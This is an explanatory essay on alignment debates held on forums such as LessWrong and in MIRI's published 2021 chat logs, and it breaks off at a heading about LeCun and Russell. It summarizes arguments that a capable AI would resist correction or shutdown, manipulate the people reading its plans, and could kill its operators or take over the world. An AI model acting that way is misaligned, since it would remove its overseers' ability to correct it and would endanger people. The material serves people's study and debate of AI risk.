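# Alignment debates in comment threads and long dialogues: what they contain, what they cost readers, and how they have been summarized

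## Why do alignment researchers argue in comments and chat logs?

AI alignment is the study of how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, especially when the system is more capable than the people in charge of it. Researchers disagree about how hard this is, how suddenly such systems will arrive, and which lines of work are likely to help. Many of these arguments took place on discussion websites, in the comments under essays, or in chat sessions that the participants later published, whereas in most sciences a student would look for such arguments in journals. Some never appeared anywhere else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, took part in a great many of them.

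### The forums and how they work

Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning, and AI has been a large part of its content ever since. In 2018 LessWrong's team launched the Alignment Forum for specialists. The two sites share a database, but only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. It had about 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Everyone else can post on LessWrong, where a member or administrator may promote the piece to the Alignment Forum. Since 2021, non-members have also been able to submit pieces to the Alignment Forum for review. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) presented the close link with LessWrong as a compromise that lets newcomers take part while established researchers keep a space to talk to each other. Every Alignment Forum post also appears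 on LessWrong, so it has a comment section on each site, and the LessWrong one can be much longer.

The EA Forum is a separate site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Anyone may post there, though a moderator checks each new user's first contribution. The moderators' guide for newcomers, *New start here*, recommends beginning with a comment, such as one that kindly rebuts a point in someone's post.

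All three sites work in much the same way. A post is an article with a title, an author and its own page, and it can be anything from a quick idea to polished research. Readers can comment below the post or reply to a particular comment. The site indents each reply under the comment it answers, so the discussion branches. A chain of replies, each answering the one above it, is a comment thread. Two people may exchange twenty replies in one thread while another thread under the same post covers something minor, such as a typo.

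Every comment has its own link, so another writer can point to an exact remark, but comments have no titles. For example, a list beneath Wei Dai's *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019) shows later pages that link to the essay. Posts appear there by title, while a comment appears only as someone's "comment on" another post, such as a wish list for website features, so the entry doesn't show what the comment argues.

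Votes largely determine what readers see first. Upvotes and downvotes change a score called karma, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. The front page ranks posts by karma and recency, and comments with more karma appear higher in their discussion. A good reply posted a week late gets few readers and therefore few votes, so it tends to stay near the bottom. In 2022 LessWrong added a separate agreement vote for comments, which lets readers mark a comment as worth reading but wrong, though neither score measures whether a reply settled the question.

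Since 2023, LessWrong has also had a dialogue format, in which a few invited people write to each other and can watch each other's text as they type. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) recommended it as easier than writing a post, because you explain yourself to one person you know instead of to anyone who might read. Readers get nuance they would normally have to overhear. Dialogues differ from essays mostly in their order. They keep points in the order the speakers thought of them, so a premise may appear long after the claim that rests on it, whereas an essayist knows the conclusion in advance and can cut the false starts. Nobody in a dialogue has to state at the end who changed their mind. The site's team suggested publishing after three or four substantial exchanges, partly to stop a dialogue from growing into "something giant". One LessWrong reader asked for a feed without dialogues, preferring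 the brevity and coherence of a single author.

### Why the arguments end up there

The forums' builders themselves gave speed as the reason. In their 2021 FAQ, they said they thought a forum more promising for a young field with no agreed methods, because it offered immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking, though they conceded that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking. By then, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments to the Alignment Forum.

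In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected the field's literature and found 2,138 Alignment Forum articles and 707 papers on arXiv, a server where computer scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. The arXiv figure was too low, since a classifier they trained later found recent papers they had missed. Theoretical work tended to go to the forum and applied work to arXiv, and the big disputes about whether alignment is feasible are mostly theoretical. Kirchner and colleagues also thought that publishing quickly had left the literature scattered and hard for newcomers to navigate.

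Commenting is also less effort than writing papers, at least for some people. Dai, an independent researcher, reported that commenting felt more like play than work, and that Dai's best ideas had come out of mailing lists and forums. An argument devised to answer one particular post would sometimes prove to apply much more widely, and Dai would then expand it into a post. But Dai also admitted to finding even posts more of an effort than comments, and to sometimes writing comments when a post would have been better. That is one route by which a general argument stays in a reply. (Dai allowed that this ease with comments might be unusual.)

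Researchers also argue in replies because people doubt different things. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better) to kill everyone. It opens by explaining that Yudkowsky tried several times to write a well-organized version and failed, because readers arrive with different ideas about why humanity would survive and "want to hear different obviously key points addressed first". An essay has to address those points in one order, while a reply can start from the doubt the other person has just expressed. An author can still write a standalone text by sorting objections into groups and answering each group in turn, but this takes a good deal more work than the replies did.

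Researchers get little credit for distillation, which means rewriting existing ideas so that they are shorter or easier to understand. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) argued that many people want to do this work but almost nobody can make a career of it, because colleagues do not count it as a real research contribution. Distillation is also slow. John Wentworth reported in *Call For Distillers* that about two months passed between having the rough mathematics of one result and publishing a decent explanation.

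David Krueger, a machine learning academic, met the same attitude when urging alignment researchers outside universities to publish. *Publish or perish* gives a stylized account of their answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they did not have time. Krueger suspected that not publishing also made researchers the gatekeepers of their work, because outsiders had to ask them about it, and made it less likely that more skilled people would outdo them. Several commenters disagreed. One thought the effort of publishing was researchers' real reason, as they said it was. Another estimated that for some projects, writing a conference paper would cut the researcher's other useful work by half or more. None of the commenters had measured how much work publishing displaces, and the amount surely varies from project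 to project.

For years, there was also no obvious place to send such a paper. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), written by the organizers of a new journal for the field, argues that traditional journals are slow and often don't know the alignment literature, and that machine learning conferences favor short-term gains in what AI can do over conceptual understanding. The new journal began inviting selected papers in 2026, and *The Alignment Journal* (2026) announced plans to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors want conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", which would cover some of what the forums contain, but they will reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section would consider position papers and literature reviews only after they had passed peer review elsewhere.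 Position papers are about the closest academic equivalent of forum arguments, so this rule makes it harder to move those arguments quickly from the forums to arXiv.

### What a paper would add

A thread may have none of the things readers expect from a published paper: peer review, even if done badly; an abstract that lets a stranger decide in a minute whether to read on; a fixed text that others can cite; and, normally, a conclusion.

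The new journal's organizers want to add a "reviewer abstract", one to three paragraphs in which a reviewer tells potential readers about a paper's strengths, its caveats and its relation to earlier work. They also considered publishing the whole review discussion instead. One of their objections was that it may meander and include disagreements that the participants only resolve later. Comment threads can have the same problems. Careful reading is also expensive when reviewers are paid, and the organizers expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on them. Commenters are unpaid and read whatever interests them.

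A commenter on Krueger's post who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong pointed out, however, that experts discuss journal articles in private and blog posts in public. When two academics settle a dispute by talking it through, they usually don't publish the conversation. A reader who wants to know the objections and how the author answered them may therefore be better off with a comment thread than a paper.

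### Research debt

Olah and Carter adapted the title "Research Debt" from "technical debt," the programming term for the extra work caused later by code that was quick to write. Research debt is the extra work readers must do when researchers publish ideas without explaining or organizing them well.

Suppose N people are trying to understand one another's ideas. If each spends effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and effort *b* on understanding each of the others, the total effort per person is roughly *a* + *bN*. When N is large, a little more effort on explaining saves much more effort on understanding, because it lowers *b*. Olah's blog posts had over 100,000 readers on average, so saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in all. A commenter, by contrast, usually has one reader in mind, so a short reply full of allusions is sensible. The debt appears only if the reply turns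 out to matter and several hundred strangers read it, each having to reconstruct what the original recipient already knew.

Olah and Carter named four causes: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and noise. The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page quotes them in full.

Poor exposition means that no good explanation of an important idea exists. This is common in threads, where a reply often assumes years of shared reading as well as knowledge of the post and the replies above it. Ideas are undigested when nobody has yet found the right analogies and language for them, and threads often discuss ideas that are still new. Even the participants can lose track of whether they disagree. Under Krueger's post, one commenter argued for publishing over several replies to another, who then pointed out that they had agreed all along. The first commenter proposed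 calling this mistake the "twitter fight fallacy", in which people take any reply as disagreement unless the writer clearly says otherwise. A later reader has to read the whole exchange to learn that the two agreed on the main point.

Noise is the flood of material that readers have no easy way to filter. Karma helps them filter it, though it favors early comments, as already described. Bad abstractions and notation are the problem that applies least to threads. Olah and Carter's example is the convention that an object with extra electrons is negative, which formal science made permanent. Commenters also coin poor terms, but others can object the same day.

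### Four terms that commenters rarely explain

Readers need some background to follow these discussions, and part of it is vocabulary. In the comments under *Announcing Dialogues*, people mention a "faster takeoff" and "my cruxes" in passing.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead an agent to the same intermediate goals. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail around the world both start by saving money. The worry is that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on.

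Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A learner driver is corrigible if they let the instructor use the second brake even when they feel sure the road is clear. If instrumental convergence holds, designers cannot expect a capable AI to be corrigible by default.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. It is called "soft" if it is gradual and "hard" if it is sudden. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about whether people would get to notice mistakes and fix them, since a hard takeoff may not leave enough time.

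A crux is a claim on which your position in a larger dispute depends, so changing your mind about the claim would change your position. For example, two friends might argue about whether to drive to a wedding or take the train only because they disagree about whether there will be parking. Parking is the crux, and they can settle the argument with one phone call. Alignment researchers often look for cruxes, and in a long thread the search can take up most of the replies.

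The debates survive in three forms. Some are exchanges of essays with comments underneath, such as the one between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Others are comment threads, where people argue in the replies to a post that may be about something else. The rest are recorded conversations, including chat logs of discussions between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him, which MIRI published in 2021.

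## What was argued in the 2021 MIRI conversations?

In September 2021, MIRI set up several Discord channels so that Yudkowsky could argue with researchers who were more hopeful about alignment. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, debated him first, and Nate Soares of MIRI moderated. By the end of November Yudkowsky had also debated Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. Others joined some of the chats or commented on them: Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk; the researchers Carl Shulman and Beth Barnes; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Rob Bensinger of MIRI.

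MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and February 2022. According to the preface of Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log, the editors fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and moved some messages for readability. They cut nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to be cited. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote summaries in shared documents, which the logs include along with other people's comments. Readers therefore often see an argument twice, first as it came up and then as Ngo understood it, with Yudkowsky's corrections.

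As Yudkowsky pointed out before publication, the early chats can be confusing because Ngo came with questions and Yudkowsky already had points he wanted to make. Some of Yudkowsky's replies therefore look evasive, but he often answers the question much later.

MIRI arranged the twelve logs in three parts, mostly according to who was talking:

| Part | Main speakers | Dates in 2021 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
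| One | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Sept. 5–12 | Pivotal acts and "consequentialism" |
| One | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Sept. 14 | Whether "consequentialism" is a useful idea; how governments will react |
| One | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Sept. 14–15 | Soft and hard takeoff |
| One | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | Sept. 18–20 | Follow-ups to the debate with Ngo |
| Two | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Sept. 20–21 | Takeoff, continued; styles of forecasting |
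| Two | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Sept. 21–22 | Trend lines, scaling laws, economic effects |
| Two | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Sept. 22–24 | Early prototypes; concrete predictions |
| Two | Several people | Sept. 23 – Oct. 2 | How to forecast technology |
| Three | Ngo, with comments | Sept. 25 | Ngo's own view |
| Three | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Oct. 4 | Scientific reasoning and pivotal acts |
| Three | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Oct. 19 – Nov. 27 | Near-term predictions; human intelligence |
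| Three | Shah, Yudkowsky | Nov. 6–14 | Why alignment might generalize badly |

Part Two also includes two essays on forecasting, one by Yudkowsky and a reply by Karnofsky.

### Pivotal acts

Ngo began by arguing that there was reason for optimism because AIs will be doing most of the work on alignment by the time the problem becomes really hard. Yudkowsky replied that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI and all of them knew better than to scale it up until it destroyed the world. After that, so many groups would have the code that restraint would fail. He concluded that someone has to use an early AGI to stop everyone else from destroying the world with a later one, which he calls a pivotal act. He thought this must take an AGI, because if people could do it unaided they could start today.

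Yudkowsky's example was to build self-replicating machines the size of molecules and have them melt every GPU, the type of chip on which developers train AI. He said this was a stand-in for an act he did not name, which would take about as much power and be about as politically unacceptable. He thought the unnamed act would be easier to align.

To perform any such act, the first AGI has to be strong enough to change the whole world's situation and safe enough not to kill everyone while doing so. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe one. He complained that most hopeful proposals make the AGI safe by making it too weak to perform the act.

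Ngo offered three candidates. The first was to have an AI do alignment research faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than having it design tiny machines, since the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. The second was to monitor every AGI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Yudkowsky answered that countries would never accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that the AI contributed little to this plan. The third was to produce evidence frightening enough to make world leaders slow AI down. Yudkowsky thought this amounted to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst skill to try to align.

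Ngo also objected that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default". The objection has some merit because, under this framing, a single act must end the danger. Several measures that each gained a few years would fail that test, even if together they gained enough time. But Ngo agreed to work within the framing and steered the conversation toward how minds work, where he felt he had more to contribute than on geopolitics. As a result, the premise that the rest of Yudkowsky's argument depends on got little scrutiny in the first two sessions.

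### "Consequentialism"

Yudkowsky next argued that any AI able to carry out a pivotal act must be doing what he calls consequentialism. He uses the word for a process that searches over possible futures and picks actions that score highly, not for the ethical theory. A cat is a modest example, because it ends up with the mouse from many different starting positions, which shows that it is steering toward that outcome.

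Ngo asked Yudkowsky about an AI that only writes plans down and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in the plan. He asked Ngo to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but its outputs would still be deadly, because killing anyone who might interfere would result in more paperclips. He argued that an AI that plans for hypothetical situations is dangerous too, since a single line of code could feed it the real situation.

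Ngo then made a weaker claim, that training might produce a planner that devoted 99% of its effort to the task and only 1% to manipulating the people who read its plans. Yudkowsky replied that if a system can design molecular machines, 1% of its thinking is plenty to work out how to kill its operators.

Yudkowsky argued that developers couldn't train an AI to do useful things without giving it this general ability to steer. He compared this to trying to build a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. The system might refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving them out of its training wouldn't make it unable to drive them, because whatever it learned for steering a red car would also work on a blue one. In the same way, he expected an AI that became good enough at very hard problems to have picked up skills that work just as well for taking over the world.

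Yudkowsky limited his claim to the minds people would stumble on first, with little time and no second chance. He said that almost any mind is possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future you could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Ngo repeatedly summarized "hard by default" as "impossible", and Yudkowsky kept correcting him.

Yudkowsky also tried to explain what makes a planner powerful, using an example about trading fruit. If you trade five apples for something on Monday, exchange it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swap the oranges for four apples, you have lost an apple and gained nothing. According to several mathematical theorems, an agent that never loses out through such a series of trades behaves as though it had one consistent set of preferences. Yudkowsky calls this property coherence. He expected training to push AIs toward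 it because incoherent agents waste effort, but this does not follow from the theorems.

### Soares's laser

After the second session, Soares wrote notes because he doubted that Ngo had received all of Yudkowsky's points. He compared a workable plan to a laser because the separate actions in a good plan support one another, much as all the light in a laser moves in step. A laser aimed at a small, distant target needs some way to refocus in fog and to redirect itself when mirrors are in the way. Similarly, a plan to change the course of history needs ways to get around obstacles that its author didn't foresee.

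Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. The people who built the AI want the laser to correct for all fog and mirrors except the ones they put there themselves. Soares thought this was a very unnatural thing to ask for, because correcting for interference is part of how such plans work.

Yudkowsky called it a good analogy. It conveyed why he thinks corrigibility conflicts with powerful planning and isn't just an extra feature that designers might forget. As evidence, he said that a roomful of people at workshops had spent days trying to design systems that would let you shut them down without also trying to make you do it, and that every design failed. These failures show that the problem is hard for people who think of agents in MIRI's terms. They are weaker evidence about trained AIs, whose designers never write down a goal.

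Soares noted that the coherence theorems do not determine what an AI aims at. A reader can therefore accept the argument so far and still hope that the AI will aim at something good, which is roughly the position Shah took in November.

### Intelligence without agency

Ngo agreed that a strongly consequentialist AI would be dangerous, but he doubted that AI had to become one before it was extremely useful. He thought AIs might soon understand the world far better than people do while being much less agentic, by which he meant lacking large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

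Ngo argued mostly by comparing how humans and neural networks learn. Evolution selected our ancestors for surviving and gaining power in their tribes, and hardly at all for doing science, so he expected an AI as good at science as Einstein to be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. People also have to relearn almost everything their parents knew, because so little of it fits in the genome. Ngo argued that this forced humans to become unusually general and agentic learners, and that developers don't put neural networks through the same process. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning with very little agency. He suggested that a later system might run brilliant experiments for a few days and then forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it on longer tasks.

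Yudkowsky accepted several of these points, including the one about the genome. But he thought Ngo was making a predictable mistake, because people who do not know how an ability works will imagine that it is easier to separate from other abilities than it is. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump things together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who had never heard of eyes, ears, or the brain areas that serve them might assume that any mind that can hear can also see. So ignorance alone does not show which way Ngo's estimate is wrong.

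Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had memorized an enormous number of shallow patterns. He suspected that adding more layers to such models would not get to AGI, for the same reason that they were not agentic. He was also wary of relying on limits that training had failed to remove. He recalled a language model that had learned to pay attention to passages of about 380 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and turned out to handle about 4,000. As for narrow scientific geniuses, he pointed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of utility.

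On September 14, Ngo and Yudkowsky turned to whether "consequentialism" is a good enough idea to support such confident conclusions. Ngo saw a precedent in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, where Yudkowsky had emphasized AIs that improve their own code. Deep learning then produced rapid progress without such self-improvement. Yudkowsky conceded that he had missed this possibility but said he had been right about a different question, which was what an AI does once it is very capable. Ngo answered that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it is used to predict what will happen.

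Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory is the formal version of Yudkowsky's idea. It scores each action *a* by adding up, over all possible outcomes *o*, the probability of the outcome times its value to the agent:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Yudkowsky and Ngo debated the theory that a consistent agent picks the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky said the theory predicts ordinary things, such as that people who want money will look for a way around a rule that stops them from making it. Ngo replied that it is easy to fit a theory to what everyone already knows, and that scientists ask for new predictions because clever people so often fool themselves. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that both have already happened. He said people who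 refuse to reason from them will use some other theory without noticing.

Soares suspected that Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much one can conclude from a given kind of evidence. Ngo had the stronger argument on one point. Yudkowsky's examples are about people, who evolved, but the disputed claim is about which kinds of mind gradient descent will find first. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors.) Knowing that people want money doesn't tell you much about which kinds of mind that process will find first.

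### One question, followed for a month

Half an hour into the first chat, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. They discussed this question across several logs, and a reader who stopped after the first log would probably misjudge both men's positions.

Yudkowsky's first reply answered a slightly different question. He said that if proving theorems could save the world, he would want researchers to drop everything and work on that. He added that his model rules out very little. Ngo tried again, suggesting that an AI trained only to prove theorems might become far better at it than any human without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky said that this underestimated how much proving theorems has in common with other thinking. Human mathematicians pursue goals too, since they look for smaller results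 on the way to larger ones.

About 25 minutes after the first question, Yudkowsky made a partial concession. If aliens promised to save us in return for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, he thought a shallow system with a huge memory and a deep search might find one. Ngo explained that he instead meant a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do. Yudkowsky guessed that a system about as smart as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, probably wouldn't destroy the world. He worried more about one at Einstein's level.

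Ngo and Yudkowsky then moved from mathematics to science, because Ngo saw theorem-proving as a simple case of solving scientific problems. Yudkowsky thought science was much more dangerous, because people have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. He added that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments, which means planning to bring about particular effects. Ngo suggested an AI that only analyzes data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be more dangerous than mathematics and less dangerous than active science, but he couldn't think of a pivotal act that used only that ability. Soon afterwards he remarked that they were returning to the question of what anyone would do with such a weakened AI, and they went on to other subjects.

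The question returned in a different form on September 8, when Ngo asked how designing molecular machines differs from predicting the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky said this might be a crux for him, because if the two tasks needed the same kind of thinking, people could perhaps build a better AlphaFold and use it safely. By then Ngo had proposed moving on, and nobody pursued the question.

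On September 25 Ngo circulated a statement of his own views. He noted that computers had mastered chess, Go and protein folding without becoming generally intelligent. He expected this pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research, and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed not to expect this. Yudkowsky objected in a margin comment that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends" (the hypothesis is a famous claim about prime numbers). He saw machines built by protein-based factories as a different order of problem. It had taken them 20 days to establish that they largely agreed about mathematics.

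Ngo and Yudkowsky then spent most of October 4 on science. Ngo argued that AIs would surpass people of low intelligence at research before reaching AGI. He said such people and Einstein have very similar brains, so it would be a strange coincidence if AI without general intelligence got stuck somewhere between them. Yudkowsky suspected that it would get stuck below both. They looked for an experiment to settle this, such as giving a person in the bottom tenth for intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because he thought GPT-3's learned ability to produce plausible sentences about economics had as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's skill at arithmetic. He also thought many published papers contained no real progress, so even an AI that got papers accepted would not have impressed him. Ngo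 pointed out that this made it hard to find a test on which they would bet differently.

Yudkowsky and Ngo made more progress by asking what it would take to invent molecular machines. Yudkowsky listed abilities such as throwing away old assumptions, inventing new concepts and deciding which questions to ask. He said a system that could do all that in unfamiliar fields would also notice that the world contains people. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but it also made him expect AGI to take longer, leaving more time to use narrow systems. He then predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky had the same feeling, although he thought math was less shallow than Go. Ngo remarked that they weren't finding strong disagreements here either, and soon suggested dropping the topic.

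Just before they dropped the subject, Ngo described two pictures of scientific discovery. In one, a scientist has to pursue each hypothesis deliberately. In the other, discoveries come from flashes of insight, which a system could have without caring about their consequences. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false, because insights come to people who have learned where to look. Ngo thought this might hold only for people, whom evolution never really trained to do science. This was a real disagreement, much narrower than the one they had started with, but they moved on to nuclear treaties and did not return to it that day.

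### Soft or hard takeoff

Christiano joined on September 14. Yudkowsky had written a criticism of Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which they then debated live. According to MIRI's index of the logs, Christiano argued for a soft takeoff. On this view, people already had the essential technology in systems like GPT-3, and more computing power would steadily increase its effects over the coming decades. Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff. In his view, nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was, and when someone found out how, AGI would probably come as a surprise and very soon be able to save or destroy the world.

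If Christiano is right, AI's influence should grow gradually and fairly predictably in the years before AGI. Yudkowsky, however, told Ngo on October 4 that he expected AI to have little effect on world GDP before AGI. He thought early systems would do one thing better than people, their owners would take the easy profits, and regulation would keep AI out of large industries such as housing and medicine. Ngo thought people would smooth out AI's progress by doing whatever it couldn't yet do. Yudkowsky accepted something like this, but saw it as a reason the economy would hardly change until an AI no longer needed people at all.

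They also differed over what past trends can show. If takeoff is soft, trend lines are informative, because the future should look like more of the same. When Ngo called the improvement of neural networks fairly continuous, Yudkowsky replied that you can always find a smooth graph afterwards. He would be impressed only if someone had used that graph at the time to predict the right abilities. So he gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, for something close to an advance prediction about GPT-3, and he considered Amodei's view similar to Christiano's. Three weeks earlier, when Ngo held expected utility theory to much the same standard of advance prediction, Yudkowsky had called it unreasonable.

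Both sides also appealed to human evolution. Our ancestors went from living much like other apes to building cities in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and Yudkowsky expected similar jumps in AI. In his September statement, Ngo gave a more specific version of a reply he credited to Christiano. He argued that chimpanzees had little culture to pass on, so there was little selection for skill at inventing and sharing technology. Once culture existed, those skills became enormously useful. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so on this view they won't get a sudden boost from acquiring it. Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages people never had, such as being able to run more and more copies of a mind, and that its history would probably contain thresholds of its own.

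Cotra joined at the start of Part Two, in a chat about what each model predicts and whether progress comes mainly from more computing power or from better designs. She had written a long report estimating when AGI might arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with quantities from biology. Yudkowsky attacked this method in an essay written as a fictional dialogue, and he gave Ngo a short version of the objection. In his example, the forecaster assumes a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trains it for 10¹³ steps at 10¹⁶ operations each, for a total of 10²⁹ operations. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use energy so differently that nobody would estimate the power consumption of one from the other, and he saw no reason to trust the comparison for computation. Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report gives a soft upper bound, not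 a best guess, and doesn't assume that today's methods will lead to AGI.

MIRI next lists Shulman's own log, which covers trend lines, scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data) and the economy. In the margins of Ngo's statement, Shulman also responded to Yudkowsky's claim that a worldwide ban on AI would require credible threats of war against allies. He pointed out that the most advanced chips all come through one supply chain, which depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print them. By October 4 Yudkowsky had come to think this might make control possible with less cooperation than he had assumed, at least for a while. They agreed that if ASML vanished, the world could replace it in ten years but not in two.

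### Does alignment generalize?

Shah agreed with more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo did. He accepted that plans with a huge effect on the world require consequentialist reasoning and that people will build AIs that produce such plans. But he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought imperfect safety measures might work up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act, the AI might turn out to have good enough goals without much effort, and people might cooperate to avoid the riskiest projects.

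Yudkowsky asked for specifics because he thought optimists stay abstract so that they can picture a powerful AI when asked whether it would be useful and a weak one when asked whether it would be safe. Shah suggested AIs that label the parts of another neural network in plain language, rewrite it as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky had always expected people to do this kind of work. He thought it would give us better evidence that our AIs were planning to kill us, but that we still wouldn't know how to build ones that weren't.

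The central question was whether an AI that behaves well while it is weak would still do so once it was strong enough for a pivotal act. Shah described an AI that learns from human ratings to write good replies to messages and posts. It is too weak to do harm, so people can correct it. Yudkowsky thought its good behavior would not last: "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". The AI would still be good at planning in the new situation, but it would no longer be willing to accept correction. He compared this to evolution, which selected our ancestors very strictly for having descendants but produced people who want many other things.

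Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He also used the car comparison against Yudkowsky, who he argued would never accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Shah asked why, then, we should assume that good behavior learned on safe tasks would vanish on dangerous ones.

Soares gave the fullest answer. He argued that skills useful for many problems come up in every problem an AI trains on and have a fairly simple structure, so training teaches them constantly. Human values don't come up in every problem, he said, and nobody knows a simple description of them. Shah replied that internet text contains a lot about human values and that training on human ratings gets quite close to them. The exchange supports Yudkowsky's side more than the car comparison does, because it gives a reason why skill and good behavior might generalize differently.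 But it also makes the outcome depend on what AIs learn from text and ratings, which researchers can study in systems much weaker than an AGI.

Part of the conversation concerned a misunderstanding about corrigibility. Shah brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which the AI is uncertain what people want and tries to learn it from their behavior. Such an AI asks questions and avoids irreversible steps, which Shah had been thinking of as corrigible. Yudkowsky, who had introduced the term, objected that the AI listens only while it still has something to learn. Once it is confident, it will ignore anyone who tells it to stop, which is fine only if it has learned the right thing. Soares explained that corrigibility is for the case in which the builders got something wrong. Shah then separated two aims he had been conflating, learning what people want and surviving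 mistakes.

Shah was most puzzled by how sure the others were. At nearly every step he agreed that a guarantee of safety would require a solution, but he didn't see why everyone would almost certainly die without one. Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets. The forces in a rocket are so large relative to the strength of its materials that mistakes tend to make it explode and hardly ever make it fly better than planned. With AGI, he argued, the first such failure would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it.

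### What they left open

The participants often tried to identify their central disagreements, and their answers differed. Soares ended the October 4 log with two cruxes. The first was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and in particular whether AIs will acquire it and quickly become frightening before weaker systems have ended the danger. The second was how easily politics and harmless AI could end the danger by themselves. Ngo took up the second and said his next step was to find governance plans he was excited about, which he expected to take "quite a long time".

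Tallinn thought the main dispute was about the shape of the space of possible minds. In his picture of Yudkowsky's view, the space has a pit, and any AI that gets close enough to the edge will fall in and improve catastrophically fast. Yudkowsky thought this very likely for any AI well above von Neumann's level but was unsure how far below that level the edge might be. That uncertainty matters for the debate with Ngo, who was counting on a useful stretch of AI progress before the edge.

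Shah suggested that the crux might be Yudkowsky's point about having to succeed on the first try. Everyone agreed that you cannot recover from building a hostile superintelligence. Shah disagreed with the stronger claim that experiments on weaker AIs teach you almost nothing about the dangerous ones. He thought that if Yudkowsky and Soares believed this claim, it would explain much of their confidence. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. He gave the example of the researchers in the 1950s who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer, and who learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

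In September, Ngo reported that the debate had left him less optimistic about governance and that he now considered AI riskier. He had found the arguments about consequentialism, which took up most of his first two sessions with Yudkowsky, less convincing than he expected. After the last log, MIRI opened a discussion of the outstanding issues on LessWrong for readers and participants.

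## Which important arguments were made in comment threads?

The people in MIRI's logs had agreed in advance to debate each other, but people can argue in comment threads without arranging it first, and leading experts sometimes do. Commenters have argued about whether a robot would resist being shut down, what MIRI's founders believed fifteen years ago, and whether MIRI's theoretical programme on "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD) was useful. In the two cases below, the comments contain arguments that are missing from the original article or post.

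### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

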